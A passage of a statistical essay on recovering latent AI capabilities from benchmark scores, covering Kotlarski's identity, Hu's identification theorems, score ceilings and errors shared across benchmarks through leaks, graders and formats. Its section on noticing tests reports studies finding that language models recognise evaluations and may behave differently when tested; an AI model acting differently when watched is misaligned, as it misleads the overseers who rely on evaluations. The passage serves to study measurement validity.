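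Their main result, which covers scores that are the sum of two hidden quantities and an error, could help with scaffolds. Here the hidden quantities would be the model's skill and the scaffold's quality. Two scores for the same model with different scaffolds have only the model's skill in common, so Kotlarski's identity gives the distribution of skill. Similarly, scores for two models with the same scaffold give the distribution of scaffold quality. This works only if a scaffold adds the same number of points to every model, and if better models do not tend to get better scaffolds.

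### How Hu reduces many factors to one

A benchmark score usually depends on several factors, but a weighted sum of scores can cancel some of them. Suppose benchmark A has loadings of 3 on mathematics and 2 on coding, and benchmark B has loadings of 1 and 2. Subtracting B's score from A's cancels coding and leaves twice the mathematical skill plus the difference between the errors. If B's loading on mathematics were 2.9, the subtraction would leave only a tenth of the mathematical skill, and the errors would be much larger than what remained.

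Hu's example has eight factors and three groups of seven benchmarks. Each group's loading matrix has a Kruskal rank of 6, so the ranks sum to 18, the minimum that Kruskal's condition requires. Any six columns of a group's matrix are linearly independent, so a weighted sum of the group's seven scores can keep one factor and cancel any five others.

To isolate factor 1, we can choose a sum from group 1 that cancels factors 2 to 6, and one from group 2 that cancels factors 4 to 8:

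- The sum from group 1 contains factors 1, 7 and 8, plus error.
- The sum from group 2 contains factors 1, 2 and 3, plus error.

The two sums have only factor 1 in common, so we can treat everything else in them as error and apply Kotlarski's identity. Repeating this for each factor gives the distributions of all eight, even though no group can separate them all. By Hu's Theorem 1, the same procedure works whenever Kruskal's condition holds.

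The theorem requires fully independent errors and also factors that are fully independent of one another. Recovering the loadings did not require independent factors. Suppose the sum from group 1 contains half of factor 7, the sum from group 2 contains half of factor 2, and these two factors have correlation 0.6. If every factor has a variance of 1, the covariance of the sums is 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.15. The method would give 1.15 as the variance of factor 1 instead of 1.

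The theorem can still apply to correlated capabilities if each capability is the sum of a general factor and a specific part, and the general factor and all the specific parts are independent of one another. Once we know the distributions of the general factor and of the part specific to mathematics, we can work out the distribution of mathematical skill.

### Fixing the relative scale

There is a gap in this argument. The sums from groups 1 and 2 have the form

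$$W_1=X+e_1,\qquad W_2=\gamma X+e_2$$

and Kotlarski's identity requires us to divide $W_2$ by $\gamma$ first. Hu's proof treats $\gamma$ as known from the loadings. But the array leaves the scale of each factor's loadings free in every group, so it does not determine $\gamma$. The covariance of the two sums doesn't either, because it also depends on the variance of the factor.

If a third sum, $W_3=\delta X+e_3$, shares no factor except $X$ with $W_1$ or $W_2$, then dividing the covariance of $W_2$ and $W_3$ by that of $W_1$ and $W_3$ gives $\gamma$, just as ratios of covariances gave the loadings of three benchmarks.

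In Hu's example, group 3 can supply such a sum:

| Group | Factors cancelled | Factors left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 7, 8 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 4, 5 |

This is possible whenever Kruskal's condition holds. With $L$ factors, a group with Kruskal rank $k$ can cancel all but $L-k$ of the unwanted factors. Under Kruskal's condition, the three groups leave at most $L-2$ unwanted factors in total. There are $L-1$ unwanted factors, so no two groups have to leave the same one.

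If the distribution of $X$ is lopsided, we can also find $\gamma$ without a third group. Suppose the third moment of $X$ is 1.5 and $\gamma$ is 2. Then the average of $W_1^2W_2$ is 2 × 1.5 = 3 and the average of $W_1W_2^2$ is 4 × 1.5 = 6. Dividing the second average by the first gives $\gamma$. Hu already assumes that every factor has a nonzero third moment, so this method adds no new assumption about the factors. The method is a simple case of an older result. According to Lewbel, Schennach and Zhang (2020), in *Identification of a Triangular Two Equation System Without Instruments*, Olav Reiersøl showed in 1950 under what conditions two measurements determine an unknown loading, and once the loading is known, one can rescale and apply Kotlarski's identity. Lewbel (2022), in *Kotlarski with a factor loading*, works out exactly what two measurements determine when the loading is unknown.

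*Factor Models* (Heckman, 2021) also deals with the loadings before the distributions, and sets one loading to 1 by convention. A convention like this is necessary because the scores don't determine the units of a capability.

### Recovering correlated factors together

Hu's Proposition 1 drops the assumption that the factors are independent, but its conditions on the benchmarks are stricter. Group 1 alone must be enough to separate all the factors, and so must groups 2 and 3 combined. This gives two noisy measurements of the whole list of factors. Kotlarski had already noted that his lemma works for lists of quantities as well as single ones, and the corresponding formula gives the joint distribution of the factors, including their correlations.

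For five factors, group 1 then needs at least five benchmarks, but the other groups can be smaller. Groups of five, four and three can be enough, which makes twelve benchmarks in total, the same as three groups of four.

The array doesn't give the right loadings when capabilities have ordinary correlations, so Proposition 1 would be more useful if researchers could get the loadings another way. To combine groups 2 and 3, researchers also need to know the groups' relative scales.

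### What the distribution says about one model

Kotlarski's identity gives the distribution of a capability across AI models, not the capability of each one. Schennach (2021) explains in *Measurement systems* that each unit has more unknowns than observations. Here each model has two scores but three unknowns, which are its capability and the errors in its two scores.

We can still estimate a model's capability by combining its scores with the recovered distribution. Suppose the capability and the errors are normally distributed, the capability has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and each error has a variance of 0.5. The precisions (inverse variances) add up to 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, so once we know a model's scores, the remaining variance is 1/5, a standard deviation of about 0.45. A model that scores 1.5 and 1.0 has an estimated capability of 1.0, and there is a 95% chance that the true value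 is between about 0.1 and 1.9. If another model's estimate is half a unit lower, the chance that it is the weaker of the two is only about 79%.

This uncertainty comes from having only two scores per model, so adding more models would not reduce it. Eight more tests with errors of the same size would cut the standard deviation to about 0.22.

The distribution is useful even without exact values for individual models. In this example, 2.3% of models are truly more than two units above average. If we averaged each model's two scores, 3.7% would appear to be that far above average, because the errors in the scores widen the spread. Kotlarski's identity corrects the percentage but does not show which models are the false positives.

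*Identification of Unobservables in Observations* argues that one can sometimes also determine the hidden value in every observation. It illustrates this with a complete population of 12 observations whose distribution is known. This does not remove the uncertainty in the normal example, where models with identical pairs of scores have different capabilities.

### Ceilings

So far we have treated every score as a straight-line function of capability, plus error. But a percentage score can't keep rising in a straight line, because it can't exceed 100%. Epoch AI uses an S-shaped curve for its index. On that curve, with a slope of 1, successive units of capability raise a score from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, so the gains shrink from 23 points to 3.

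If two tests have exactly the same curve, Kotlarski's identity still works, but $X$ is now the accuracy a model would have without error. A capability with a symmetric distribution could look lopsided on this scale, because the strongest models' accuracies would cluster near 100%.

It is worse when the curves differ. Here are the expected scores of three models on an easy test and a hard one, with difficulties of −2 and 2:

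| Capability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 50% | 2% |
| 0 | 88% | 12% |
| 2 | 98% | 50% |

Even with no measurement error, the middle model scores 9 points above average on the easy test and 9 points below average on the hard one. No single $X$ can account for both scores as $X$ plus independent noise. A linear analysis might need a second factor to explain the scores, although the models differ in only one capability.

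*Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (Ogut and Yin, 2026) studies curved measurements using six measures of how exposed occupations are to AI. The estimated relation between exposure and employment differs by a factor of eleven across these measures. Ogut and Yin treat each measure as a different curve of the same hidden exposure, and drop one that seems to capture something else. With at least four measures, they can estimate how far each curve bends away from the average of all the curves. For the five they kept, this bending left an uncertainty of only about 1.2% either side of the combined estimate.

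But they have to assume that the average curve is straight. If all the measures bend in the same way, the result is indistinguishable from measuring exposure on a different scale. Benchmarks have this problem, since percentage scores all flatten out near 100%. Comparing benchmarks can show that one flattens earlier than another, but not what the scale of capability would look like without flattening.

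### Noise that depends on accuracy

Schennach calls an error "strongly classical" if it is independent of the true value and averages zero, and "weakly classical" if it only averages zero for each true value. The sampling noise in percentage scores is only weakly classical, because it shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. On 200 questions, its standard deviation falls from about 3.5 points at 50% accuracy to about 1.5 at 95%. Weakly classical errors are enough to identify Hu's loadings but not the distributions.

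The covariance of two scores is still the variance of true accuracy, but $E[X_1^2X_2]$ now includes the average of $Xe_1^2$, which is no longer zero because weaker models have larger errors. Suppose half of all models have a true accuracy of 85% and half 95%, so that the distribution is symmetric and its skewness is 0. With 200 questions, the calculated skewness is −0.08. With 30 questions, as in a short mathematics competition, it is −0.53, which is what we would expect if 63% of the models had the higher accuracy.

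Lewbel and colleagues point out that full independence can often be replaced by subindependence, which requires only that the characteristic function of a sum equal the product of the parts' characteristic functions. Sampling noise generally doesn't satisfy this condition either. Under subindependence, the third moment of a score would equal the sum of the third moments of accuracy and error, but the average of $Xe_1^2$ is generally nonzero and breaks that equality.

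Several remedies are available:

- With three tests, one can average $X_1X_2X_3$ instead. This product never squares an error, so it gives the correct third moment. By the same reasoning, four tests give the correct fourth moment.
- In Kotlarski's identity only $e_2$ has to be independent of the capability, so it makes sense to use the test with more questions as $X_2$.
- Sampling noise follows a known formula, so one can estimate its effect on each moment and subtract it. Other errors that depend on capability, such as a grader's trouble with unusual answers, are harder to correct because nobody knows their formula.

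Stretching the scores, as Kearns did, helps with ceilings but not with noise. On the stretched scale, the typical error with 200 questions is about 0.14 at 50% accuracy and 0.32 at 95%. The noise is therefore larger for strong models, whereas before stretching it was larger for weak ones. A perfect score also becomes infinite.

### Identification without straight lines

*Instrumental Variable Treatment of Nonclassical Measurement Error Models* (Hu and Schennach, 2008) gives a more general theorem. It allows scores to depend on capability through unknown curves instead of a straight line, and allows the errors to depend on capability too. Applied to three groups of benchmarks, the theorem requires the groups' scores to be independent once the capabilities are fixed.

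The argument resembles simultaneous diagonalisation, which recovered a list of pass rates for each hidden class. The continuous version recovers a distribution of scores for each level of capability. It does not determine which level each distribution belongs to, just as diagonalisation could not determine which class was which.

Hu and Schennach solve this by assuming that some measure of the centre of one score's errors, such as the mean, median or mode, is zero at every level of capability. For AI models, one could choose a reference benchmark and define a model's capability as the median score that models of its level would get on it. This is partly a choice of units, like setting one loading to 1. Schennach notes that a limit that cuts off extreme values does not change the median, as long as the limit does not reach the centre. But if the strongest models would all have a median of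 100%, the reference benchmark cannot distinguish them.

The main drawback is that each of the three groups must be injective. Each group then needs at least as many benchmarks as there are capabilities, so five capabilities would take 15 benchmarks instead of 12. Strictly speaking, no test with a fixed number of questions is injective for a continuous capability. Two hundred questions allow only 201 different scores, and the distribution of those scores determines at most the first 200 moments of true accuracy, though this loss hardly matters in practice.

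Hu (2025) tries to relax injectivity for curved relations as well, using the signal rank, which extends the Kruskal rank beyond weighted sums. A group has a signal rank of at least $k$ if, for any $k$ capabilities we pick, we can transform its scores without losing information so that each picked capability has its own new score. Each of these $k$ scores must respond to its own capability in a way that loses no information, and must not depend on the other $k-1$, but it may depend on capabilities we did not pick. When the relations are linear and the errors are independent of the capabilities, the signal rank equals the Kruskal rank.

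By Hu's Theorem 2, the distributions are identified if the three signal ranks sum to at least $2L+2$ and several other assumptions hold, some of which would be hard to check for benchmarks.

In the linear case, the array gives the loadings, and the Kruskal ranks follow from them. Signal ranks are harder to calculate in the nonlinear case, which has no such first step. We would have to know how the scores depend on the capabilities before we could tell whether the theorem applies. Noise that depends on accuracy can also lower the signal rank. Subtracting one percentage score from another may cancel coding's effect on the average difference, but the size of the remaining noise may still depend on coding. The difference then still carries information about coding, which the definition does not allow.

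The theorem also assumes that the capabilities are independent and that group 3 can separate all of them. Hu suspects that a longer proof could do without the second requirement, which rules out describing correlated capabilities as a general factor plus independent specific parts. If the general factor rises by one unit and every specific part falls by one, the capabilities and scores all stay the same. So no re-expression of the scores can isolate the general factor, however many benchmarks the group contains.

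The hardest of Hu's assumptions to assess is that the joint distribution of models' scores on two versions of a test would determine both the distribution of the capability and how the test responds to it. The errors on the two versions have the same distribution and are independent once capability is fixed. If the errors are also simply added to the capability and independent of it, the assumption follows from Kotlarski's identity. Otherwise the assumption can easily be false. For example, suppose half of all models pass each version with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2. Then 34% of models would pass both versions and 34% would fail both. The results would be the same if 36% of models passed each version with probability 0.9 and the other 64% with probability 0.275.

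For hidden classes, a third test resolves this kind of ambiguity. Hu's proof constructs three suitable scores for each capability, one from each group, but uses them only in pairs. Hu and Schennach's theorem could probably be applied to all three at once. Their condition on the centre of the errors, which is much easier to interpret, would then replace the assumption about repeated measurements.

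## What goes wrong when benchmarks share data, writers or graders?

Hu's results assume that errors in different groups are unrelated. To see what happens when they are related, we can add a shared error $u$ to the linear model. It might be the help that a model gets from leaked questions, or a grader's liking for its style. With one capability $X$ and one benchmark from each group, the scores are

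$$X_1=m_1X+a_1u+e_1,\quad X_2=m_2X+a_2u+e_2,\quad X_3=m_3X+a_3u+e_3$$

The loadings $m$ measure how strongly each benchmark responds to the capability $X$, and the $a$'s measure how strongly it responds to the shared error $u$. The $e$'s are errors unrelated to $X$, $u$ and one another. We measure everything relative to the average model, so $X$, $u$ and the $e$'s all average zero.

If $u$ affects only one group and is unrelated to the capability, it is ordinary within-group error and does no harm. Otherwise, the harm depends on how many groups $u$ affects and whether it is related to the capability.

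### Case 1: the error reaches all three groups

Suppose that $u$ is independent of the capability. If we multiply the three scores and average over models, only two terms remain:

$$E[X_1X_2X_3]=m_1m_2m_3E[X^3]+a_1a_2a_3E[u^3]$$

The second term has the same form as the first, so a lopsided $u$ adds one component to the array, just as another capability would.

For example, let each group contain benchmark A, whose questions leaked, and benchmark B, whose questions did not. Both have a loading of 1 on the capability, and A also has a loading of 1 on the leak. If the third moments are 1.5 for the capability and 0.5 for the leak, the cross-moment is 2 for three A's and 1.5 for every other combination. The slices for group 3's two benchmarks are

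$$T_A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1.5\\1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix},\quad T_B=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

$T_B$ contains only the factor that affects both benchmarks equally. Subtracting $T_B$ from $T_A$ leaves 0.5 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, which is the factor that affects only A. The three groups each have a Kruskal rank of 2, and the ranks sum to 6, which is enough for two components, so no other pair fits.

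The decomposition separates the leak from the capability, but we can't tell from it which is which. The column (1, 1) could be mathematical skill and (1, 0) the leak. The same numbers would arise if (1, 1) were the taste of a grader that marks all six benchmarks, and (1, 0) a skill that only the A's test. Zhao and colleagues face the same problem with AI judges. One of their rules of thumb is to prefer the factor that affects all judges about equally and reject one that affects only a few. Under that rule, we would take (1, 1) to be the capability, which is right if the shared error is a leak and wrong if it is a grader's taste.

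The extra column also reduces the number of capabilities that Kruskal's condition allows. Three groups of four benchmarks allow at most five factors, so if one is a shared error, only four can be capabilities. Three groups of five would allow five capabilities plus the error, because their Kruskal ranks can sum to 15 and six factors require a sum of at least 14.

A shared error does more harm when capabilities are correlated. The hypothetical design with OpenAI, Scale AI and LiveBench benchmarks had a general factor and four specific parts, and its Kruskal ranks summed to exactly the required 12. A shared error raises the requirement to 14. Adding benchmarks cannot raise the sum, because each group already has the highest possible Kruskal rank, 4. Kruskal's condition could hold again only with six or more correlated capabilities.

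The design can still meet the weaker condition of Lovitz and Petrov if each group gains a fifth benchmark. The six columns can then have an ordinary rank of 5 in each group, and the sum of 15 exceeds the required 14. The five columns without $u$ have a rank of 4 in each group, and the sum of 12 equals the required minimum. This works only if the new benchmark responds to $u$ in a way that the specific parts cannot reproduce.

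A shared error can also be impossible to separate from a capability. If a leak raises each benchmark's score in proportion to that benchmark's loading on mathematics, the columns for the leak and for mathematics are proportional. When this is true in all three groups, the leak and mathematics merge into one component. In the simplest case, every loading is 1 and every score is $X+u$ plus independent error, so no analysis of the scores alone could distinguish $X+u$ from a capability.

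An analyst may also leave $u$ out and fit too few factors. For normally distributed judge scores, Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on the bias from fitting a single factor. They scale the vectors of estimated and true judge weights to length 1. The distance between the two vectors is then at most twice the ratio of the confounders' strength to the strength of true quality, provided this ratio is at most one half. If the confounders are a tenth as strong as quality, the angle between the vectors is at most about 11 degrees.

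### Case 2: the error reaches two groups

Now suppose that $u$ affects groups 1 and 2 but not group 3, and is still independent of everything else. The product of the three scores includes terms such as $a_1a_2m_3\,u^2X$ and $a_1m_2m_3\,uX^2$. Because $u$ and $X$ are independent, the average of $u^2X$ is the variance of $u$ times the average of $X$, which is zero. The average of $uX^2$ is also zero, because $u$ averages zero. The shared error therefore drops out of the array, and the loadings within each group are still correct.

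Hu's assumptions exclude this case, but we can still recover the loadings because the proof uses only the averages of the triple products. We do have to subtract each benchmark's average first. Without this step, if the capability averaged 2 and $u$ had a variance of 0.3, the $u^2X$ term would add 0.6 to a cross-moment with loadings of 1.

This is an example of a general rule that Robeva and Seby (2020) prove in *Multi-Trek Separation in Linear Structural Equation Models* for linear systems driven by independent sources. In such a system, the average product of three centred variables can differ from zero only if a single source affects all three. If one source affects only the first and second variables and another affects only the second and third, both pairs may be correlated, but the average product of all three is zero.

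We can't make this distinction from covariances. Suppose that all loadings are 1, the capability has a variance of 1, and a different error with a variance of 0.3 links each pair of groups. All three covariances are then 1.3. They are also 1.3 if a single error with a variance of 0.3 reaches all three groups. The two cases differ only in their triple products, and only if the single error is lopsided.

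### What Case 2 does to the covariances

The shared error adds a term to the covariance of the two groups it affects:

$$\mathrm{cov}(X_1,X_2)=m_1m_2\,\mathrm{var}(X)+a_1a_2\,\mathrm{var}(u)$$

*Conditioning on the pre-test versus gain score modeling* (2021) describes the same problem in schools, where pupils often take the same standardised test before and after a course, so both scores contain a common error. The covariance between the two scores' errors is the variance of the common error multiplied by each score's loading on it.

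Let all loadings on the capability be 1, let the capability have a variance of 1, and let a shared error add 0.3 to the covariance of benchmarks 1 and 2. The covariances are 1.3, 1 and 1, and the formula for three benchmarks gives:

| Benchmark | True squared loading | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 × 1 / 1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.3 × 1 / 1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 × 1 / 1.3 | 0.77 |

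The estimated loadings are 1.14, 1.14 and 0.88, which makes the two contaminated benchmarks look better than they are and the clean one look worse. If each benchmark also has its own error with a variance of 0.5, the capability accounts for 56% of the variance in benchmarks 1 and 2 and 67% in benchmark 3. The estimates would be 72% for benchmarks 1 and 2 and 51% for benchmark 3. Weighting the benchmarks by these estimates would give the least weight to benchmark 3, even though it measures the capability best.

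The mistake carries over to Hu's method if we use covariances to fix the groups' relative scales. Every benchmark in group 3 then appears to respond to the capability only 0.77 times as strongly as it really does, relative to the other groups.

Kotlarski's identity goes wrong in a simple way. With loadings of 1, the scores from groups 1 and 2 are

$$X_1=(X+u)+e_1,\qquad X_2=(X+u)+e_2$$

These are two noisy measurements of $X+u$ with independent errors, so the identity applies and returns the distribution of $X+u$. If $X$ and $u$ are both normally distributed, the recovered variance is 1.3 instead of 1, and the analysis would place 4.0% of models more than two units above average, when the true figure is 2.3%. Groups 1 and 3 would have given the right answer, because only one of them contains $u$, which is then part of that group's error. If all three groups share a symmetric error $u$, however,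 the error doesn't show up in the array, and every pair gives the distribution of $X+u$.

When the shared error affects the two groups to different degrees, the identity returns

$$\phi_X(t)\,\phi_u(a_2t)^{a_1/a_2}$$

The recovered variance is then $\mathrm{var}(X)+a_1a_2\,\mathrm{var}(u)$, which can be too large or too small. If one benchmark's grader rewards long answers and the other's penalises them, $a_1$ and $a_2$ have opposite signs, and capability seems to vary less than it does. In general, the expression given by Kotlarski's identity need not be the characteristic function of any distribution.

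A shared error also makes benchmarks look more precise than they are. Researchers often estimate measurement error from how much repeated measurements disagree. Kim and Song (2024), in *Double Machine Learning with Mismeasured High-Dimensional Controls*, use this approach for economic data. They note that its assumption of uncorrelated errors fails when something like a person's reporting bias enters every measurement. In the example, the shared error $u$ cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, leaving $X_1-X_2=e_1-e_2$. The average of the two scores has an error variance of 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, but estimating it from their disagreement gives only 0.25.

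This cancellation can be useful when someone tests a model on one benchmark before and after extra training. If the shared error is the same both times, it drops out of the measured improvement, but it still affects any comparison with other models.

### Case 3: the error depends on capability

Leaked test problems may help capable models more than weak ones. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained language models on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test problems. For any number of copies, larger models benefited more. The gains vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, so the models had memorised solutions rather than become better at mathematics.

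When $u$ is related to $X$, the terms that vanished in Case 2 can remain:

$$E[X_1X_2X_3]=m_3\left(m_1m_2E[X^3]+(a_1m_2+m_1a_2)E[uX^2]+a_1a_2E[u^2X]\right)$$

The $uX^2$ term arises when the average score gain from a leak varies with capability and is correlated with $X^2$. The $u^2X$ term arises when the size of the shared error varies with capability.

In the earlier example, a fifth of models are two units above average and the rest are half a unit below. If a leak adds one point to the scores of strong models and nothing to those of weak ones, it changes their scores relative to the average model by +0.8 and −0.2, which is exactly $0.4X$. A benchmark with a true loading of 1 then has an apparent loading of 1.4, even if the leak affects only one group of benchmarks. If it affects every benchmark in all three groups, we can't use the scores to separate memorisation from skill, and the capability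 seems to vary 40% more than it does.

The average gain is only part of the problem, because some strong models saw the leaked questions and others did not. Leaving the average gain aside, suppose the shared error has a variance of 1.5 among strong models and 0 among weak ones. Its overall variance is 0.3, as in Case 2, but now

$$E[u^2X]=0.2\times1.5\times2=0.6$$

Let groups 1 and 2 each contain a leaked benchmark A and a clean benchmark B, with loadings of 1 on the capability, and let group 3 be clean. For any group 3 benchmark with a loading of 1, the slice is

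$$\begin{pmatrix}2.1&1.5\\1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Without the leak, all four entries would be 1.5. An analyst who fits a single factor to this slice by least squares would conclude that A responds to the capability about 22% more strongly than B does, although the true loadings are equal.

Adding a second factor does not help, because different pairs of factors fit equally well. In the true pair, one factor affects A and B equally and the other affects only A. In another pair, one factor affects A 1.4 times as strongly as B and the other affects only the clean benchmark B. A second slice resolved this ambiguity in Case 1, but here every slice is a multiple of the same table, because the extra term contains group 3's loading on the capability. The two components therefore have proportional columns in group 3, so its Kruskal rank is 1 and the rotation problem returns. Hu's assumptions rule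 this case out even if we count $u$ as a factor, because they require that the value of one factor not help predict the average square of another.

It isn't clear how strong this effect is in current models, or even what direction it has. The largest model that Schaeffer and colleagues trained had only 344 million parameters. When they trained models for longer on fresh text, the benefit of the leak shrank, and larger models lost it more readily. If the most capable models have also seen the most fresh text, a leak might help them less than it helps weaker ones, which would reverse the sign of the biases in the examples.

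### Which mechanisms lead to which case?

Any mechanism can lead to different cases, depending on how the analyst groups the benchmarks.

| Mechanism | Source of the shared error | Likely case |
|---|---|---|
| Reused questions | A model's luck with particular questions counts in several benchmarks | 2, with a little of 3 |
| One team's writing style | Some models are more used to the style | Harmless within one group, otherwise 1 or 2 |
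| Common answer format | Some models handle the format better | 1 if all groups use it, 2 if two do |
| Leaks into training data | Models remember answers or have practised the task | 3 if the gain depends on capability, otherwise 1 or 2 |
| One AI grader | The grader favours certain styles or models | 1 or 2, depending on how many groups it marks |
| Models that notice tests | Models behave differently when tested | 1, or 3 if capable models notice more |

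**Reused questions.** *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reports that 38.2% of the benchmarks it reviewed reuse data from earlier benchmarks or human exams. The overlap can be hard to guess from a benchmark's subject. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports about 100 pairs of identical questions between GSM8K, a math benchmark, and ToolQA, a test of tool use.

If two 500-question tests share 100 questions, their errors from the choice of questions have a correlation of about 100/500 = 0.2. Because these errors are smaller for models that get nearly everything right, Case 2 here also involves a small amount of Case 3, and $E[u^2X]$ is usually negative.

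**Style and format.** *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of 32 models on 89 benchmarks and found that correlations between benchmarks partly reflect question format, such as multiple choice or true-false, and whether the benchmarks belong to the same family. Grouping benchmarks by maker keeps each team's style within one group, but a format that every maker uses will still appear in every group.

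Wu and colleagues also found that benchmarks meant to test logic often measure the ability to follow instructions. If the aim is to measure logic alone, that ability is a source of shared error.

*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) distinguishes leaked test questions from excessive training on a type of task. Leaked questions affect only the benchmarks that contain them, but training on a type of task can raise scores in every group that tests it, even if all the questions are new. Such training is therefore more likely to lead to Case 1.

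**Graders.** Zhao and colleagues list several biases of AI judges, including a tendency to overrate answers from models in their own family. If only a tenth of the models belong to the judge's family, this error is skewed across models. If the same judge marked all three groups, the error would appear in the array as a separate factor.

Ordinary software can cause the same problem. Schaeffer and colleagues found, and helped to fix, a fault in a widely used testing program that made it accept only about 70% of MATH's own reference solutions. A fault that lowered every model's score equally would affect only the average. But some models may write their answers in the rejected forms more often than others, and they would lose points on every benchmark that uses the program.

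**Noticing tests.** A model that recognises a test may change its behaviour, for example by refusing more requests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models are better at detecting tests, which would point to Case 3. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, studied 11 models from three families and found no such smooth trend within families, and in some families larger models were worse at detecting tests.

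The cues models use to recognise tests may also change with model size. According to *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), small models recognise tests mainly by their format, while models with close to 12 billion parameters rely more on reasoning about the situation and on remembering the benchmark. The shared error might then link benchmarks of the same format for small models and famous benchmarks for larger ones, so no single set of $a$'s would describe both groups of models. But recognising a test need not change a model's score. Manek found that signs of recognition were consistently stronger inside the models than in their behaviour.

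### Why more benchmarks of the same origin do not help

Suppose several benchmarks all measure $X+u$, each with an independent error of its own. If $u$ has a variance of 0.3 and each separate error has a variance of 0.5, the average of $n$ benchmarks has an error variance of

$$0.3+\frac{0.5}{n}$$

This is 0.8 for one benchmark, 0.35 for ten and 0.305 for a hundred. The separate errors average out, but the shared one stays.

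In Case 2, adding benchmarks of this kind to groups 1 and 2 only makes the estimate of the covariance between the groups more precise. The covariance itself stays at 1.3. In Case 1, a new benchmark helps to separate $u$ from the capability only if it responds to them in a new ratio. In the example with benchmarks A and B, a second leaked benchmark with the same loadings as A would repeat a row already in the matrix, so the Kruskal rank would remain 2.

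Replacing the questions regularly, as LiveBench does, makes old leaks useless but doesn't correct a bias in how the questions are generated. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design* distinguishes the capability, the process that generates questions and the particular questions in one test. If the process favours competition-style problems, every new set will favour them too. Developers can also learn from the published sets what the process tends to produce, and train for it.

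Adding benchmarks with unrelated errors helps. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) describes a simulation in which one of several measures is invalid, and adding valid ones reduces the bias. Similarly, if one benchmark in ten contains $u$, the shared error has a weight of 1/10 in the average and adds only 0.003 to the error variance. If five benchmarks contain $u$, it adds 0.075, and if all ten do, it adds the full 0.3.

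## How much error do AI evaluations share in practice?

Researchers use "correlated errors" to mean two things. The first is that one model's scores are too high, or too low, on several benchmarks at once. This shared error biases Hu's method when benchmarks are the channels and AI models are the units. The second is that several models give the same wrong answer to the same question. This matters when the models serve as judges, because the judges are then the channels and the answers they mark are the units.

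Different models can make errors on the same questions without any model's scores being wrong in the same direction across benchmarks, and the reverse can also happen. If a question has a wrong answer key, every model that knows the right answer loses a point. These errors coincide perfectly, but if all the models lose the point, only the benchmark's average changes, and the method subtracts averages. Suppose instead that a grader wrongly rejects a random tenth of one model's correct answers on every benchmark, and none of any other model's. That model's scores are too low on every benchmark, but the points it loses are unrelated to which questions other models get wrong.

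Coinciding answers among models are easier to measure than errors shared across benchmarks, because measuring them requires only the models' answers and a reliable answer key. When scores on several benchmarks rise together, the cause may be a shared error or a capability that the benchmarks all measure.

### Six explanations of one leaderboard

The most direct evidence about benchmarks comes from *AI Cartography*, by Hardy, Reuel and colleagues. They used the answers that 4,287 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard gave to more than 20,000 questions from six benchmarks: IFEval, BIG-Bench Hard, MATH Level 5, GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (multi-step informal reasoning) and MMLU-Pro (knowledge of many subjects). They drew a small random set of questions from each benchmark, fitted six possible structures to the answers, and repeated this 400 times.

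In the table, "fit" measures how well a structure reproduces the correlations between questions. A perfect fit is 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. "Prediction" measures how well the structure predicts answers that weren't used to fit it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Structure | Fit | Fit with shuffled labels | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor per benchmark, all uncorrelated | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
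| One general factor | 0.76 | – | 0.90 |
| Benchmark factors that depend on a general factor | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| One factor per benchmark, correlated | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| General factor plus uncorrelated benchmark factors (bifactor) | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| General factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

Hardy and colleagues preferred the bifactor structure, which fitted significantly better than every simpler structure in all the repetitions. No other structure predicted new answers better. The last structure in the table fitted better still, but its predictions were much worse, which suggests it was fitting noise.

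None of the six structures explained all the dependence between questions. Questions from different benchmarks were generally more closely related than the fitted structures implied. The researchers show that a trait missing from the analysis, such as how well a model keeps to a required format, would have this effect. If the trait affects two questions, it adds to their covariance, just as the shared error $u$ did for two benchmarks.

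But a missing capability would have the same effect. For example, knowledge of chemistry might help with some questions in both GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Four of the structures cannot represent a skill that only some of the benchmarks share. The two with correlated benchmark factors can, but only as a correlation between whole benchmarks, not between the particular questions that need chemistry. The leftover dependence is therefore only an upper limit on shared error, and that limit holds only if the fitted factors have not absorbed some of the shared error.

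For the shuffled-labels column, the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random and refitted the structures. The bifactor structure's fit fell only from 0.84 to 0.80. The general factor alone, which ignores the labels, reaches 0.76, so nearly half of what the benchmark factors add to the fit remains when the labels are random. Some of the dependence must therefore be between questions from different benchmarks, and an analyst who puts each benchmark in its own group cannot assume that errors in different groups are independent.

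Hardy and colleagues also split the variance in benchmark scores by source. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43%, the account that submitted the model for 9%, the model's architecture for 4% and its type of tuning for 2%. The 9% is an advantage or disadvantage that an account's models have across all six benchmarks. It may reflect better training data, which would make the models more capable, or practices that raise scores without raising capability.

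Finally, they ranked the models by the general factor, estimated together with the effects of size, tuning and contributor. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's. But only one of the roughly 43 models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%, although about 90% of them stayed in the top 10%. Of the models in the bottom 1%, 64% stayed there.

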